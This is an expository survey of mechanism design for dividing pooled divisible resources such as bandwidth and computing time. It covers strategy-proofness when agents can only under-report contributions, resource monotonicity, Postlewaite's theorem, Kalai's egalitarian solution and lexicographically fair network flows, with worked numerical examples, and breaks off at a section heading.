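# Resource monotonicity and continuity as conditions for truthful allocation of divisible goods

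## Dividing a pooled resource when contributions are private

Mechanism design studies rules that turn people's reports into a joint decision when those people know things the rule's designer does not. In one such problem, several agents each contribute some amount of a divisible resource, such as bandwidth or computing time, to a common pool, and a central rule divides the total among them without payments. Only the agent itself knows how much it has, and it can contribute less than that. Whether it can gain by holding some back depends partly on two conditions, resource monotonicity and continuity.

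*Mechanism Design for Route Allocation in Multiple-commodity Network* (Liu, Liu and Tang, 2014) describes a small case from computer networks. User A wants a file from server 1 and user B wants one from server 2, but each has a slow link to the server they need. A has a fast link to server 2, and B has a fast link to server 1. If each user fetches the other's file and passes it on, both downloads finish sooner than they would over the direct links.

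Each user's machine can carry only so much traffic, and only the user knows the limit. Relaying B's file uses capacity that A's own download could have used. So A has a reason to understate its limit, since it might relay less and still keep most of the benefit of B's relaying. B has the same incentive, and if both understate their limits, they relay less for each other and rely more on the two slow links. Whether understating benefits a user depends on how the central rule changes the allocation when that user reports a lower limit.

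### The model

A year later, the same three researchers stated the problem in general form in *Mechanism design for resource allocation* (Liu, Liu and Tang, 2015). There are $n$ agents. Agent $i$ has a contribution $s_i$, the amount of resource it truly has, and sends the centre a report $s_i'$. A contribution can be a single number, like a user's bandwidth, or a list of numbers, as when each agent brings some processors and some memory. Public information is everything that all parties know, such as the network layout and file sizes.

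An outcome is a complete division of the resource, specifying who gets how much and, in a network, over which routes. The feasible set $F(s_1, \dots, s_n)$ contains every outcome that is possible with contributions $s_1, \dots, s_n$. For example, a group with two processors cannot hand out three. A mechanism $M$ maps the reports and the public information to a single outcome, which must lie in the feasible set that the reports define.

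Agent $i$'s utility $u_i(o)$ measures how good outcome $o$ is for that agent. In the network case, utility is the negative of the download time, which is the file size divided by the flow the user receives, so more flow means higher utility. Each agent also has an outside option $r_i$, the utility it gets by not taking part. For A and B, this is the utility of using the slow direct link. A mechanism is individually rational if it gives every agent $i$ a utility of at least $r_i$.

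In this model, an agent's utility depends on the outcome and on public information, but not on the agent's own contribution. Capacity that A hides is therefore worth nothing to A, who cannot sell it elsewhere or use it for a second download. A's only possible reason to hide it is to change the outcome. The assumption that hidden capacity is worthless fits a user whose unused bandwidth goes to waste, but it fits poorly when a farmer hides grain, because the farmer can still eat it.

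Liu and colleagues also let the outside option depend only on public information, but in other settings it grows with what the agent owns. *Credit Fairness* (Zahedi and Freeman, 2026) studies shared computing pools, in which an agent that stays out can still run its jobs on its own machines. A mechanism has to match what those machines would have delivered.

### Reports that can only be too low

A mechanism is strategy-proof, or truthful, if no agent can gain by a false report, whatever the others report. Write $s_{-i}$ for the reports of everyone except $i$. The requirement is then

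$$u_i\big(M(s_i, s_{-i})\big) \ \ge\ u_i\big(M(s_i', s_{-i})\big) \quad \text{for every } s_i' \le s_i .$$

Agents might also under-report as a group. Definitions of group strategy-proofness differ on whether a successful group lie must benefit all of its members or only one. The 2015 paper uses a demanding version, which requires that if any set of agents under-reports, no agent inside or outside the set ends up better off than if everyone had reported honestly.

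The inequality above leaves out reports that are too high. Liu and colleagues explain in a footnote that these can lead to an infeasible allocation, which the centre can easily detect and punish. If A claims room for ten units but has room for only six, the centre may route nine units through A's machine, and three of them will not arrive.

That argument covers only the claimed resources that the outcome uses. If an agent overstates its resources and the centre never collects the excess, the lie would go undetected. Such a lie is mostly harmless if the mechanism chooses the best outcome by some fixed standard and a larger report only adds feasible outcomes. Suppose the outcome chosen under the inflated report is feasible with the true resources. It is at least as good as every outcome in the larger set, so it is also a best outcome under the honest report, and the lie can only affect which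 of several tied outcomes the mechanism chooses.

Other models of exchange make the same assumption. In *Strategyproof Multi-Item Exchange Under Single-Minded Dichotomous Preferences* (2019), an agent can declare only items that it really has. Such limits on lying are called partial verification, which *Partial Verification as a Substitute for Money* (Ceppi, Kash and Frongillo, 2018) treats as a replacement for payments. The paper builds on earlier results, including one about a government that auctions business licences for cities and prevents overbidding by checking that a winning company has enough goods in stock. If each company wants only one particular bundle of cities, any allocation rule that could be made truthful with payments is truthful with this check alone. This no longer holds if companies would accept either of two bundles. Ruling out exaggeration therefore removes many possible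 lies, but a designer must still show that agents can't gain from the others.

Asking agents directly for their contributions also raises a technical concern. Liu and colleagues appeal to the revelation principle, by which a designer loses nothing by considering only mechanisms that ask agents for their private information and give them reason to answer truthfully. The principle can fail when agents are unable to send every message. Goel and Hann-Caruthers (2020), in *Project selection with partially verifiable information*, point to Green and Laffont's nested range condition, which restores it. Under this condition, an agent that can make a false report can also make any report it could make if that false report were true. Under-reporting meets the condition because, for example, an agent with ten units can claim seven, an agent with seven can claim four, and the agent with ten can claim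 four as well.

Goel and Hann-Caruthers then solve a problem with one agent that shows what makes the case of several agents hard. A principal has to pick one of $N$ projects. The agent knows how profitable each project is to the principal, has its own favourites, and can understate the profits but not overstate them. A mechanism is truthful if and only if it puts some projects "on the table" based on the reported profits, never removes a project from the table as those profits rise, and picks the agent's favourite project on the table. Such a mechanism is truthful because understating can only take projects off the table. Conversely, let the table contain every project that the agent could obtain by some permitted report. If the mechanism picked anything but the agent's favourite among these, the agent would send the report that yields the favourite, and the mechanism would not be truthful.

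When A reports more to a common pool, more outcomes become possible. But A is not guaranteed its favourite, because the centre has to weigh A's interests against everyone else's. The outcome the centre judges best in the enlarged set may well be worse for A than the old one.

### Private amounts and private tastes

Most of mechanism design treats preferences, rather than contributions, as private. The chapter *Strategy-Proof Allocation Mechanisms* describes the standard setting, in which agents report their preferences and can misrepresent them. The central obstacle is the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, which states that with three or more possible outcomes and no limits on what people may prefer, only a dictatorship is strategy-proof. Researchers have therefore looked for narrower classes of preferences. *Mechanism Design without Money* (Schummer and Vohra, 2007) surveys the main cases: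 choosing a point on a line when everyone has a single ideal point, trading indivisible goods, and matching people with each other.

An allocation of divisible goods is proportionally fair if, under a switch to any other allocation, the agents' percentage gains and losses in utility would sum to zero or less. This allocation is easy to compute, but *Truthfulness, Proportional Fairness, and Efficiency* (Cole, Gkatzelis and Goel, 2012) reports that no truthful mechanism delivers it exactly when tastes are private. The paper presents approximations instead.

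Even models that look almost identical to the pooled problem often treat contributions as known and needs as private. In Zahedi and Freeman's model, agents contribute fixed, known endowments to a shared pool but can misreport how many units they need in each round.

In the model of Liu and colleagues, the centre knows exactly how every agent ranks the outcomes but not which outcomes are possible. This makes the problem easier in one respect, because agents can lie only about what the group has, not about their own tastes. The results on private tastes do not carry over automatically, in either direction.

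### Max-min, leximin and the serial optimum

Truthfulness alone is easy to achieve. A mechanism that ignores all reports and leaves everyone with the outside option is truthful but useless. The centre also wants a good outcome, and there are several ways to define the best one.

The max-min standard maximises the lowest utility. Leximin does the same, then maximises the second lowest, and so on. Some authors, including Zahedi and Freeman, use "max-min" to mean leximin. The serial optimum takes the agents in a fixed order and maximises the first agent's utility, then the second's given the first's, and so on.

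Suppose three agents contribute 3, 4 and 5 units to a pool, for a total of 12. An agent's utility is the number of units it receives and can use. Agent 1 can use at most 2 units, and everyone knows this limit. The others can use any amount. Outside options are zero unless the table lists another value.

| Standard | Agent 1 | Agent 2 | Agent 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Max-min, a wasteful optimum | 2 | 2 | 2 |
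| Max-min, a lopsided optimum | 2 | 2 | 8 |
| Leximin | 2 | 5 | 5 |
| Serial, order 1, 2, 3 | 2 | 10 | 0 |
| Serial, order 3, 2, 1 | 0 | 0 | 12 |
| Serial, order 1, 2, 3, outside options of 1 | 2 | 9 | 1 |

The lowest utility cannot exceed 2, because agent 1 cannot use more than two units. Every division that gives agent 1 two units and the others at least two each is therefore a max-min optimum, including one that discards half the pool. Leximin selects a single division, as does the serial optimum once the order is fixed. Under the serial optimum, agent 3 gets everything or nothing depending on the order, though outside options slightly reduce this effect.

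Leximin and the serial optimum are also Pareto efficient, meaning that no feasible outcome makes one agent better off without making another worse off. Max-min alone does not guarantee this, as the first row shows.

### Flows in networks

When the resource is bandwidth, the feasible set is described by a flow network, a structure mathematicians have studied since the 1950s. A flow network consists of nodes joined by links, and each link has a capacity, the most it can carry per second. A flow sends an amount along each link that is at most the link's capacity. It also satisfies conservation, meaning that as much comes in as goes out at every node except the source, where the flow starts, and the sink, where it ends.

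A cut splits the nodes into two sides, with the source on one and the sink on the other. Its capacity is the total capacity of the links from the source's side to the sink's side. Everything that reaches the sink has to cross every cut, so no flow can exceed the capacity of any cut. Ford and Fulkerson (1956), in *Maximal Flow Through a Network*, proved that the largest possible flow equals the smallest cut capacity. T. Harris, who was studying railways, had brought them the problem.

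The textbook chapter *Maximum Flows & Minimum Cuts* gives a short proof. A flow is not the largest possible if more can be sent along some path from source to sink, using links with spare capacity or cancelling flow that runs the opposite way. If there is no such path, the proof uses the set of nodes that can still be reached from the source in the same way. Every link leaving this set is full and every link entering it is empty, so the flow equals the capacity of the cut around the set, and no flow can be larger.

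In the relay problem, the private limit belongs to a user's machine, which is a node. The standard method (Erickson, 2016) replaces the node with an entrance and an exit, joined by a link whose capacity is the node's limit. Suppose a user has a direct link of capacity 2 to its server and can also download through a relay. The link from the server to the relay has capacity 10, and the link from the relay to the user has capacity 8. If the relay reports a capacity of 5, the user can receive 7, and the smallest cut consists of the direct link and the relay itself. Each additional unit the relay reports lets the user receive one more unit, until the report reaches 8 and the relay's link to the user is full. Larger reports have no further effect. This example shows how the relay's report affects the user, but not whether the relay gains from reporting truthfully.

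The relay's demand is separate because the relay needs its own file. When several users each need a file from a particular server, the problem has several commodities, because the flows share the links but A cannot use B's file. The maximum flow then no longer equals the minimum cut in general. In a counterexample from Ford and Fulkerson, three links of capacity 2 connect three outer nodes to a hub, and each outer node ships to the next one around the hub. Separating all three pairs requires cutting two links, with a total capacity of 4. But each unit shipped uses capacity on two links, and the total capacity is 6, so at most 3 units can be shipped.

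Without cuts, one can compute such flows by linear programming, which maximises a linear expression subject to linear equations and inequalities. Let $x_i$ be the flow that user $i$ receives and $f_{i,e}$ the part of user $i$'s traffic on link $e$. Conservation gives one equation for each user at each intermediate node, and the capacity of link $e$ gives $\sum_i f_{i,e} \le c_e$. User $j$'s report enters only as the upper limit on total traffic into node $j$. To maximise the lowest flow, one adds a variable $t$, requires $x_i \ge t$ for every user, and maximises $t$. To find the serial optimum, one maximises $x_1$, fixes it at that value, then does the same for $x_2$ and so on through the list.

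This works because a user's file can travel over many routes at once. Liu and colleagues showed in 2014 that if each user must use a single route, even finding a feasible solution is NP-complete. An efficient method for the general case is therefore unlikely to exist.

### When a larger report never hurts

An agent's utility does not depend on its true contribution, which could be any amount, and the agent can lie only by reporting less than the truth. Strategy-proofness therefore holds exactly when, for any fixed reports by the others, each agent $i$'s utility never falls as its own report rises.

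The example with 12 units shows how an agent's utility curve can fall as its report rises. A mechanism might always return a max-min optimum but have no fixed rule for distributing what is left over. With honest reports, it returns the division 2, 2, 8. If agent 2 reports 1 unit instead of 4, the pool appears to hold 9, and the mechanism returns 2, 5, 2. Both outcomes are max-min optimal for the reports, but agent 2 gains three units by hiding three that were of no use to it. The larger report hurt agent 2 even though it removed no feasible outcomes. A growing feasible set is therefore not enough to ensure that an agent's utility never falls as its own report rises. The problem is to find what further condition, either on the environment or on how the mechanism selects an outcome, would ensure this.

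## Hidden endowments and the fairness of growth: results from the 1970s to the 1990s

A trader can end up worse off by bringing more goods to a market, just as an agent can by reporting more to a common pool. Economists showed this in the 1970s for exchange economies, in which each agent starts with a bundle of goods, called its endowment, and trades some of it for other goods. The standard rule for such economies is the Walrasian rule, which sets prices so that supply equals demand when every agent buys its favorite bundle among those it can afford.

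Suppose a seller owns 1.5 units of a good $x$ and cares only about money. The buyer's utility is its money plus $4x - x^2$, so it keeps buying until the price equals $4 - 2x$. If the seller sells all 1.5 units, the price is 1 and the revenue is 1.5. If the seller first destroys half a unit, the price is 2 and the revenue is 2. The seller gains 0.5, while the buyer's benefit from trading drops from 2.25 to 1.

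A seller with 1.9 units would earn 0.38 by bringing all of them to market, but could earn 2 by destroying 0.9 units first. As the endowment approaches 2 units, the revenue from bringing everything approaches zero, so the relative gain from destroying units has no upper limit. *The Incentive Ratio in Exchange Economies* (2016) measures the largest factor by which an agent can multiply its utility through manipulation, and also finds no limit when agents destroy endowments.

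Thomson (1979), in *The Equilibrium Allocations of Walras and Lindahl Manipulation Games*, mentions destroyed crops and false reports of oil reserves as well-known cases of people manipulating their endowments. The temptation to do so is weaker in a market with many traders, because each has little influence on the price.

### Giving away, destroying and hiding

An agent can even gain by giving goods away. Gale (1974) constructed a three-trader economy in which a gift benefits both giver and receiver at the third trader's expense. Kang and Rasmusen (2016), in *The Transfer Paradox*, rebuild the example with rounder numbers. Traders 1 and 2 each own 100 apples, and trader 3 owns 200 units of butter. All three consume the goods in fixed proportions. Trader 1 wants four units of butter per apple, trader 2 wants four apples per unit of butter, and trader 3 wants equal amounts.

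Without a gift, apples and butter have the same price, and trader 1 consumes 20 apples and 80 units of butter. Now trader 1 gives 20 apples to trader 2, who spends little of this wealth on butter. Demand for butter falls and its price halves. Trader 1 ends up with about 27 apples and 107 units of butter, more of both than before. Trader 2 gains too, but trader 3, who sells butter, has their consumption fall from 100 units of each good to about 67 of each.

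Aumann and Peleg (1974) showed that the gain does not depend on anyone receiving the goods, since a trader can profit from simply destroying some of its endowment. Lahiri (2008), in *Manipulation of market equilibrium via endowments*, gives an example with two traders who have the same utility function:

$$u(x,y) = \begin{cases} x + 8y & \text{if } y \le \tfrac{2}{3}x, \\ \tfrac{19}{5}(x+y) & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

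Trader 1 owns two units of $x$ and trader 2 owns one unit of $y$. Because $x$ is plentiful, a unit of $y$ trades for eight units of $x$, and trader 1 can end up with 0.4 units of $x$ and 0.2 of $y$, for a utility of 2. If trader 1 destroys one unit of $x$, the goods become equally scarce and trade one for one. Trader 1 then gets half a unit of each good, which is more of both than before, and a utility of 3.8.

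If trader 1 hides the unit of $x$ instead of destroying it, prices change in the same way, but the trader can consume the hidden unit afterwards. The trader then has 1.5 units of $x$ and 0.5 of $y$, for a utility of 5.5. Hiding goods is at least as profitable as destroying them, provided that the owner does not mind having more. A rule that prevents gains from hiding therefore also prevents gains from destruction, but the converse does not hold.

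Traders might also exaggerate their endowments. Thomson (2010), in *Borrowing-proofness of the Lindahl rule in Kolm triangle economies*, models this as traders borrowing goods to enlarge their endowments, then returning them after the rule has been applied to the larger total. Requiring proof of ownership is a practical remedy for exaggeration, but there is no comparable remedy for hiding, because traders cannot easily prove that they own nothing more.

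### Postlewaite's theorem

Postlewaite (1979) showed that the problem extends beyond the Walrasian rule. In exchange economies, every rule that is Pareto efficient and individually rational sometimes rewards an agent for hiding part of its endowment. Individual rationality here means that every agent ends up with at least the utility of the endowment it reports.

To prove this, it is enough to find one economy in which every efficient and individually rational outcome gives someone a reason to hide goods. Suppose agent 1 owns 3 units of $x$ and 1 unit of $y$, while agent 2 owns 1 unit of $x$ and 3 units of $y$. Their utilities are

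$$u_1 = \min(y,\ 0.9x + 0.1y), \qquad u_2 = \min(x,\ 0.9y + 0.1x).$$

Both agents want the two goods in equal amounts. Once the amounts are equal, only agent 1 gains from extra $y$ and only agent 2 gains from extra $x$, and both gains are small. Without trade, each agent has a utility of 1.

When both agents report honestly, an efficient outcome must give each agent as much $x$ as $y$. Otherwise each agent would hold a surplus of one good that the other agent values more. Since there are four units of each good, the two utilities add up to 4, so at least one agent has a utility of at most 2. Suppose this is agent 1. The economy is symmetric, so the same argument works for agent 2.

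Agent 1 now hides two units of $x$ and reports one unit of each good, so the reported total is 2 units of $x$ and 4 of $y$. An efficient rule cannot give agent 2 more $y$ than $x$, because agent 1 could use the extra $y$ and agent 2 could not. So if agent 1 receives $x_1$ units of $x$, agent 2 receives at most $2 - x_1$ units of each good, and agent 1 gets at least $2 + x_1$ units of $y$.

Individual rationality also guarantees agent 1 a utility of at least 1, so $0.9x_1 + 0.1y_1 \ge 1$. Since $y_1$ is at most 4, $x_1$ must be at least $2/3$. After adding the two hidden units, agent 1 has at least $2\tfrac{2}{3}$ units of each good and a utility of at least $2\tfrac{2}{3}$. Its utility would have been at most 2 if it had reported honestly.

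The argument fails if agent 1 destroys the two units. Agent 2 must keep a utility of at least 1, which requires one unit of $x$, so agent 1 gets a utility of at most 1.2. Agent 1 would therefore lose by destroying these goods under a rule that gives each agent a utility of 2 when both are honest.

Thomson (2007), in the survey *Fair Allocation Rules*, points out that some efficient and individually rational rules never hurt an agent whose own endowment grows, so agents cannot gain by destroying their goods under these rules. This conflicts with Lahiri's description of Postlewaite's result as covering destruction as well as hiding.

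One rule of this kind fixes a utility scale for each agent and gives everyone the largest possible equal gain over the utility of their own endowment. Suppose all agents want all goods, so that the rule can always equalise gains without waste. Now let agent $i$'s endowment grow, and suppose that $i$'s utility falls. The utility of $i$'s endowment has not fallen, so $i$'s gain must be smaller. Everyone else's gain is then smaller too, and since their endowments are unchanged, they are all worse off. But the old outcome is still possible if the additional goods are thrown away, and it is better for everyone, which contradicts efficiency.

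In the market for $x$, the seller with 1.5 units and the buyer can create a total benefit of 3.75, so the equal-gains rule gives each of them 1.875. If the seller destroys half a unit, the total drops to 3 and the seller gets 1.5. The seller therefore loses by destroying the half unit under this rule, whereas the seller gained by doing so at the market price.

Lahiri's example shows that a rule can prevent agents from gaining by destroying part of their endowments and still reward them for hiding it. Agent 1 collects all the gains from trade, and agent 2 receives exactly what its reported endowment is worth to it. Agent 2 has two units, the first worth 1 to it and the second 0.5. If it reports both, it gets 1.5. If it hides one, it receives 1 for the reported unit and consumes the hidden one, which is also worth 1, for a total of 2.

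Yi (1991), in *Manipulation via Withholding*, proved that Postlewaite's result does not depend on individual rationality. Every efficient rule sometimes rewards hiding, even when the owner recovers only part of what it hid. Thomson had studied this case of partial recovery in 1987 for individually rational rules. If the owner recovers everything, rules that are not individually rational reward hiding because they sometimes leave an agent with less than its endowment is worth, and that agent can do better by hiding its whole endowment and keeping it.

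Atlamaz and Klaus (2007) studied the same manipulations for indivisible goods. As Lahiri notes, they found that in general no rule is both efficient and immune to manipulation through endowments. For two agents with sufficiently simple preferences, some efficient and individually rational rules make destroying endowments unprofitable, but for some other preferences no such rule does. The argument from equal gains does not help because gains often cannot be equalised when items must stay whole.

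Hidden capacity is worthless in Liu and colleagues' model, so hiding it is the same as destroying it. Postlewaite's theorem therefore does not rule out an efficient and truthful mechanism. The problem that Aumann and Peleg found remains, because the rule may reward an agent for having less.

### Solidarity when resources grow

A separate line of research treated growth as a matter of fairness. In its standard model, the agents own the goods together, and nobody in particular is responsible for an increase. A rule is resource-monotone if no agent loses when the resources grow. This condition is motivated by solidarity, since it seems unfair for some agents to lose when there is more to divide.

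Violations of resource monotonicity have caused political trouble. In *Resource-monotonicity and Population-monotonicity in Connected Cake-cutting*, Segal-Halevi and Sziklai (2017) recount that the United States once used a method for distributing seats in Congress that would have given Alabama fewer seats if the total number had increased. Legislators eventually replaced it with a method that avoids this problem but no longer guarantees each state its proportional number of seats, rounded up or down.

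Kalai (1977) developed a monotone rule for bargaining problems. A problem consists of the set $S$ of utility combinations that the agents can reach together, and the utility $d_i$ that each agent $i$ gets if they fail to agree. His egalitarian solution gives all agents the same gain $g$ and makes it as large as possible:

$$u_i = d_i + g \ \text{ for every agent } i, \qquad \text{with the largest } g \text{ that } S \text{ allows.}$$

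If $S$ grows while the disagreement utilities stay the same, the old outcome is still available and still gives all agents equal gains. The largest equal gain therefore cannot shrink, so every agent's utility rises or stays the same, whatever the shape of the new set.

Equal gains can be wasteful, though. In the earlier example with 12 units, the egalitarian solution is the wasteful max-min optimum that gives each agent 2. If agents can always throw utility away, the solution is weakly efficient, meaning that no feasible outcome is better for everyone. If there were such an outcome, each agent could discard just enough of its improvement to make the gains equal again at a higher level.

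Other common rules lack this monotonicity. In *Bargaining, Production, and Monotonicity in Economic Environments*, Chen and Maskin (1999) study two agents who split one unit of a good equally and use it in production. When one agent's technology improves and the other's worsens, the set of reachable utility combinations can grow while the second agent's utility drops from 3/4 to 1/2.

They also prove that, when two agents divide production inputs, the egalitarian solution is the only rule that is efficient, treats agents with identical utility functions equally, and never hurts anyone when technology improves. They defend the last requirement on grounds of both fairness and incentives, since without it an agent might benefit from damaging another's production.

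### The conflict with equal division

Kalai's solution may leave an agent worse off than an equal share of all goods would. Moulin and Thomson showed in *Can everyone benefit from growth?* (1988) that no rule for dividing several goods can always be Pareto efficient, resource-monotone and at least as good for everyone as equal division.

An example from shared computing proves this. Each of agent 1's jobs needs 2 processors and 1 unit of memory, and each of agent 2's jobs needs 1 processor and 2 units of memory. An agent's utility is the number of jobs it completes, including fractions of jobs. Suppose a rule has all three properties.

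The pool first has 3 processors and 6 units of memory. An equal share is 1.5 processors and 3 units of memory, enough for agent 2 to complete 1.5 jobs. The rule must let agent 2 complete at least that many, which takes at least 1.5 processors. That leaves at most 1.5 processors for agent 1, who can therefore complete at most 0.75 jobs.

If the pool has 6 processors and 3 units of memory instead, agent 2 gets at most 0.75 jobs, by the same reasoning with the roles reversed.

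Consider a pool with 3 processors and 3 units of memory. It is smaller than both of the other pools, so resource monotonicity implies that each agent completes at most 0.75 jobs here. But this pool contains exactly enough for each agent to complete one full job. The rule's outcome is therefore inefficient, which contradicts the assumption.

Efficiency and the equal-division guarantee each constrain the outcome in a different pool, and monotonicity links the pools. The conflict arises because the guarantee changes as the pool grows. Extra memory raises what agent 2 could do with half of everything, and agent 2 needs processors from agent 1 to reach that higher level.

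According to Thomson's survey, the conflict remains even if the guarantee is weakened so that each agent need only be as well off as with some fixed percentage of the total resources, however small. The proofs use preferences under which the goods are poor substitutes, and the smaller the percentage, the closer these preferences must be to fixed proportions. *Can everyone benefit from growth?* proves a second impossibility, which replaces the equal-division guarantee with the requirement that no agent receive more of every good than another.

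Simple rules can satisfy two of the three properties at once. Equal division is resource-monotone, but it is inefficient in the small pool, where each agent would complete only 0.75 jobs. A rule that gives both agents the same number of jobs is efficient and resource-monotone in the three pools above, but it violates the equal-division guarantee in the larger ones.

| Processors, memory | Jobs under equal division | Jobs under equal job counts | Jobs under dominant resource fairness |
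|---|---|---|---|
| 3, 3 | 0.75 and 0.75 | 1 and 1 | 1 and 1 |
| 3, 6 | 0.75 and 1.5 | 1 and 1 | 0.75 and 1.5 |
| 6, 3 | 1.5 and 0.75 | 1 and 1 | 1.5 and 0.75 |

The last column shows a rule that Ghodsi and colleagues proposed in 2011 for computing clusters. An agent's dominant share is the largest fraction it receives of any resource. The rule raises all agents' dominant shares equally until a resource that they need runs out. In the pool with 3 processors and 6 units of memory, each agent gets half the processors, so agent 1 completes fewer jobs than it would if the pool had half as much memory.

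### How much depends on the goods

If the goods can replace each other easily enough, the conflict disappears. Bogomolnaia and Moulin (2016), in *Competitive Fair Division under additive utilities*, assume that an agent's utility is the sum of the values of what it receives, so no good makes another more useful. They compare two rules. The competitive rule gives each agent the same budget and finds prices at which supply equals demand. Their egalitarian rule measures each agent's utility as a fraction of what the agent would get from all the goods, and equalises these fractions as far as efficiency permits.

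The competitive rule is efficient, at least as good for everyone as equal division, and resource-monotone. The egalitarian rule, which equalises the fraction of their own total value that agents receive, is not resource-monotone. Suppose three agents divide three goods, and each agent values a different one at 3 and the other two at 1. Each agent receives its favourite, which is 3/5 of its total value. Then a fourth good is added, worth 4 to agents 2 and 3 and nothing to agent 1. If agents 2 and 3 share it equally, each has 5 out of a possible 9, which is less than 3/5. To equalise the fractions, the egalitarian rule gives them some of agent 1's favourite good, which reduces agent 1's utility from 3 to about 2.8. Kalai's solution avoids this problem because its starting points don't change with the resources.

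Cake-cutting is the division of something like land or time whose parts people value differently. A division is proportional if each of $n$ agents gets at least $1/n$ of the total by its own valuation. If agents can use several separate pieces, the rule that maximises the product of their utilities is efficient, proportional and resource-monotone. But Segal-Halevi and Sziklai prove that if each agent can use only one connected piece, no efficient and proportional rule is resource-monotone.

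They then look for rules that are only weakly efficient. One rule gives everyone a connected piece of the same absolute value and makes that value as large as possible. It is resource-monotone but not proportional. Equalising each piece's value relative to the whole cake instead achieves proportionality, but loses resource-monotonicity because the value of the whole cake changes as the cake grows. The computing example has the same trade-off. For two agents, they find a rule that is weakly efficient, proportional and resource-monotone, but they leave open whether one exists for more agents.

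### Truthfulness about needs and about contributions

Resource monotonicity also guards against sabotage. Bogomolnaia and Moulin observe that if a rule lacks it, some agent may gain by destroying common goods or by failing to discover new ones. This is a different problem from lying about preferences, and a rule can prevent either one without preventing the other.

Bogomolnaia and Moulin note that when agents need goods in fixed proportions, the egalitarian rule is group strategy-proof with respect to preferences but not resource-monotone. In the computing example, this rule coincides with dominant resource fairness, so agent 1 cannot gain by misstating how many processors and how much memory its jobs need.

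But suppose agent 1 contributes 3 of the 6 units of memory. If it reports them, the pool has 3 processors and 6 units of memory, and agent 1 completes 0.75 jobs. If it hides them, the pool has 3 of each, and agent 1 completes one job. So a rule can reward agents for misreporting their contributions even when they can't gain by misreporting their needs.

More recently, Brandl, Suksompong and Teh (2026) studied strategy-proofness and resource monotonicity together in *Fair Division with Binary Valuations*, where each agent either wants or does not want each indivisible good. In this setting, leximin and maximising the product of utilities select the same outcomes. The paper shows that, for two agents, a rule must select these outcomes if it is strategy-proof about preferences, resource-monotone and nearly free of envy, and meets three technical conditions. None of these requirements follows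 from the others, so strategy-proofness does not imply resource monotonicity even when combined with the rest. When agents can value goods to different degrees, maximising the product of utilities is neither strategy-proof nor resource-monotone.

### Three statements about growth

The pooling problem requires distinguishing three statements. Let $s$ and $s'$ be two lists of reports, where no agent reports more in $s'$ than in $s$.

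- **Growing feasible sets:** every outcome that is feasible under $s'$ is also feasible under $s$, so $F(s') \subseteq F(s)$.
- **Shared gains:** no agent is worse off under the larger reports, so $u_j(M(s')) \le u_j(M(s))$ for every agent $j$.
- **Own gains:** no agent is worse off when only its own report grows, so $u_i(M(s_i', s_{-i})) \le u_i(M(s_i, s_{-i}))$ whenever $s_i' \le s_i$.

An environment is resource-monotone if the feasible set grows when resources increase, whatever mechanism is used. In the fairness literature, a resource-monotone rule is a mechanism under which agents share the gains from that increase. Despite the similar names, neither property guarantees the other.

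The previous section showed that own gains are equivalent to strategy-proofness when hidden resources are worthless. Shared gains imply own gains, because when one agent reports more, one entry in the list increases and the rest stay the same. A mechanism with shared gains is therefore strategy-proof in this case.

Shared gains also protect against groups of agents who under-report together. The whole list of reports is then smaller than the honest one, so nobody inside or outside the group can be better off. Liu and colleagues use this demanding definition of group strategy-proofness.

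A mechanism can be truthful without shared gains. Suppose it gives the entire pool to the agent with the largest report and breaks ties by a fixed order. Reporting more can only help an agent win the pool or make the pool larger, so each agent reports honestly. But if agent 3 has the largest report and agent 2 then finds enough resources to overtake it, agent 3 loses everything.

The example with 12 units showed that growing feasible sets alone do not imply truthfulness, but the cause there was careless tie-breaking. The computing example has a different cause. Additional memory can stay unused, so it removes no feasible allocation, yet agent 1 gains by hiding it under dominant resource fairness. In each of the two pools, only one efficient outcome equalises the dominant shares, so there are no ties to break, and the gain comes from how the rule changes the allocation when the pool is larger.

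Under Kalai's egalitarian solution, all agents share the gains when the feasible set grows, but only if their outside options stay fixed. Suppose the buyer in the market for $x$ acquires one unit. It then needs less from the seller, and the total benefit from trading falls from 3.75 to 1. Under equal gains, the seller's share drops from 1.875 to 0.5, although there is more $x$ than before. The buyer's utility from $x$ and trade rises from 1.875 to 3.5, so the extra unit benefits the buyer but harms the seller.

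## Fair flows between suppliers and demanders, 1974 to 2013

When a flow network has several sources, many different flows can deliver the same maximum total, some of them divided very unequally among the sources. Chandramouli (2014) points out in *Network Resource Allocation Under Fairness Constraints* that research on maximum flows generally does not distinguish between them. The choice matters if each source belongs to an agent who wants to send as much as it can. Careless tie-breaking can also let agents gain from false reports, as in the example with 12 units.

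Nimrod Megiddo proposed the lexicographically optimal flow as a fair choice in 1974 and published an algorithm for it in 1977. It applies leximin to the amounts the sources send. This flow always delivers the maximum total. If a larger total were possible, some source with spare capacity could send more along a path to a sink, cancelling opposite flow on the way. No other source would have to send less, so the original flow would not have been lexicographically optimal.

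### Computing the fair flow by hand

Suppose suppliers A, B and C can each send up to 12 units of a good, and supplier D can send up to 4. There are four demanders:

| Demander | Accepts up to | Has links to |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | A |
| 2 | 8 | A, B |
| 3 | 7 | A, C, D |
| 4 | 3 | D |

A network like this, in which every link joins a supplier to a demander, is called bipartite. The links have unlimited capacity. Supplier $i$ has capacity $s_i$, demander $j$ accepts the amount $d_j$, and $f(X)$ is the set of demanders that at least one supplier in group $X$ can reach. The group cannot send more than the demanders in $f(X)$ accept.

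The algorithm sets the same cap $\lambda$ for every supplier, except that a supplier with less capacity than $\lambda$ keeps its own limit. It then raises $\lambda$ from zero. At first, all suppliers can send as much as their caps allow. This ends when some group's caps add up to everything its demanders accept:

$$\sum_{i \in X} \min(\lambda, s_i) \ =\ \sum_{j \in f(X)} d_j .$$

At this point, the cut with $X$ and $f(X)$ on the source's side is a minimum cut, so an ordinary maximum-flow computation can find the group. If several groups qualify, the algorithm takes the largest. It fixes the group's shares, removes the group and its demanders, and continues with the others.

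| Cap $\lambda$ | What happens | Shares fixed |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | D reaches its own capacity | none yet |
| 6 | C and D can send 6 + 4, and demanders 3 and 4 accept 7 + 3 | C sends 6, D sends 4 |
| 8 | B can send 8, and demander 2 accepts 8 | B sends 8 |
| 10 | A can send 10, and demander 1 accepts 10 | A sends 10 |

A has a link to demander 3 but does not use it. If A took over two of the units that C sends to demander 3, A would send 12 units and C only 4. The total would still be the maximum of 28, but the flow would be less equal.

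Groups that the algorithm removes later always have higher caps. Otherwise, the later and earlier groups would together have exhausted their demanders by the time the algorithm reached the earlier cap, and it would have removed both at once.

### The uniform rule

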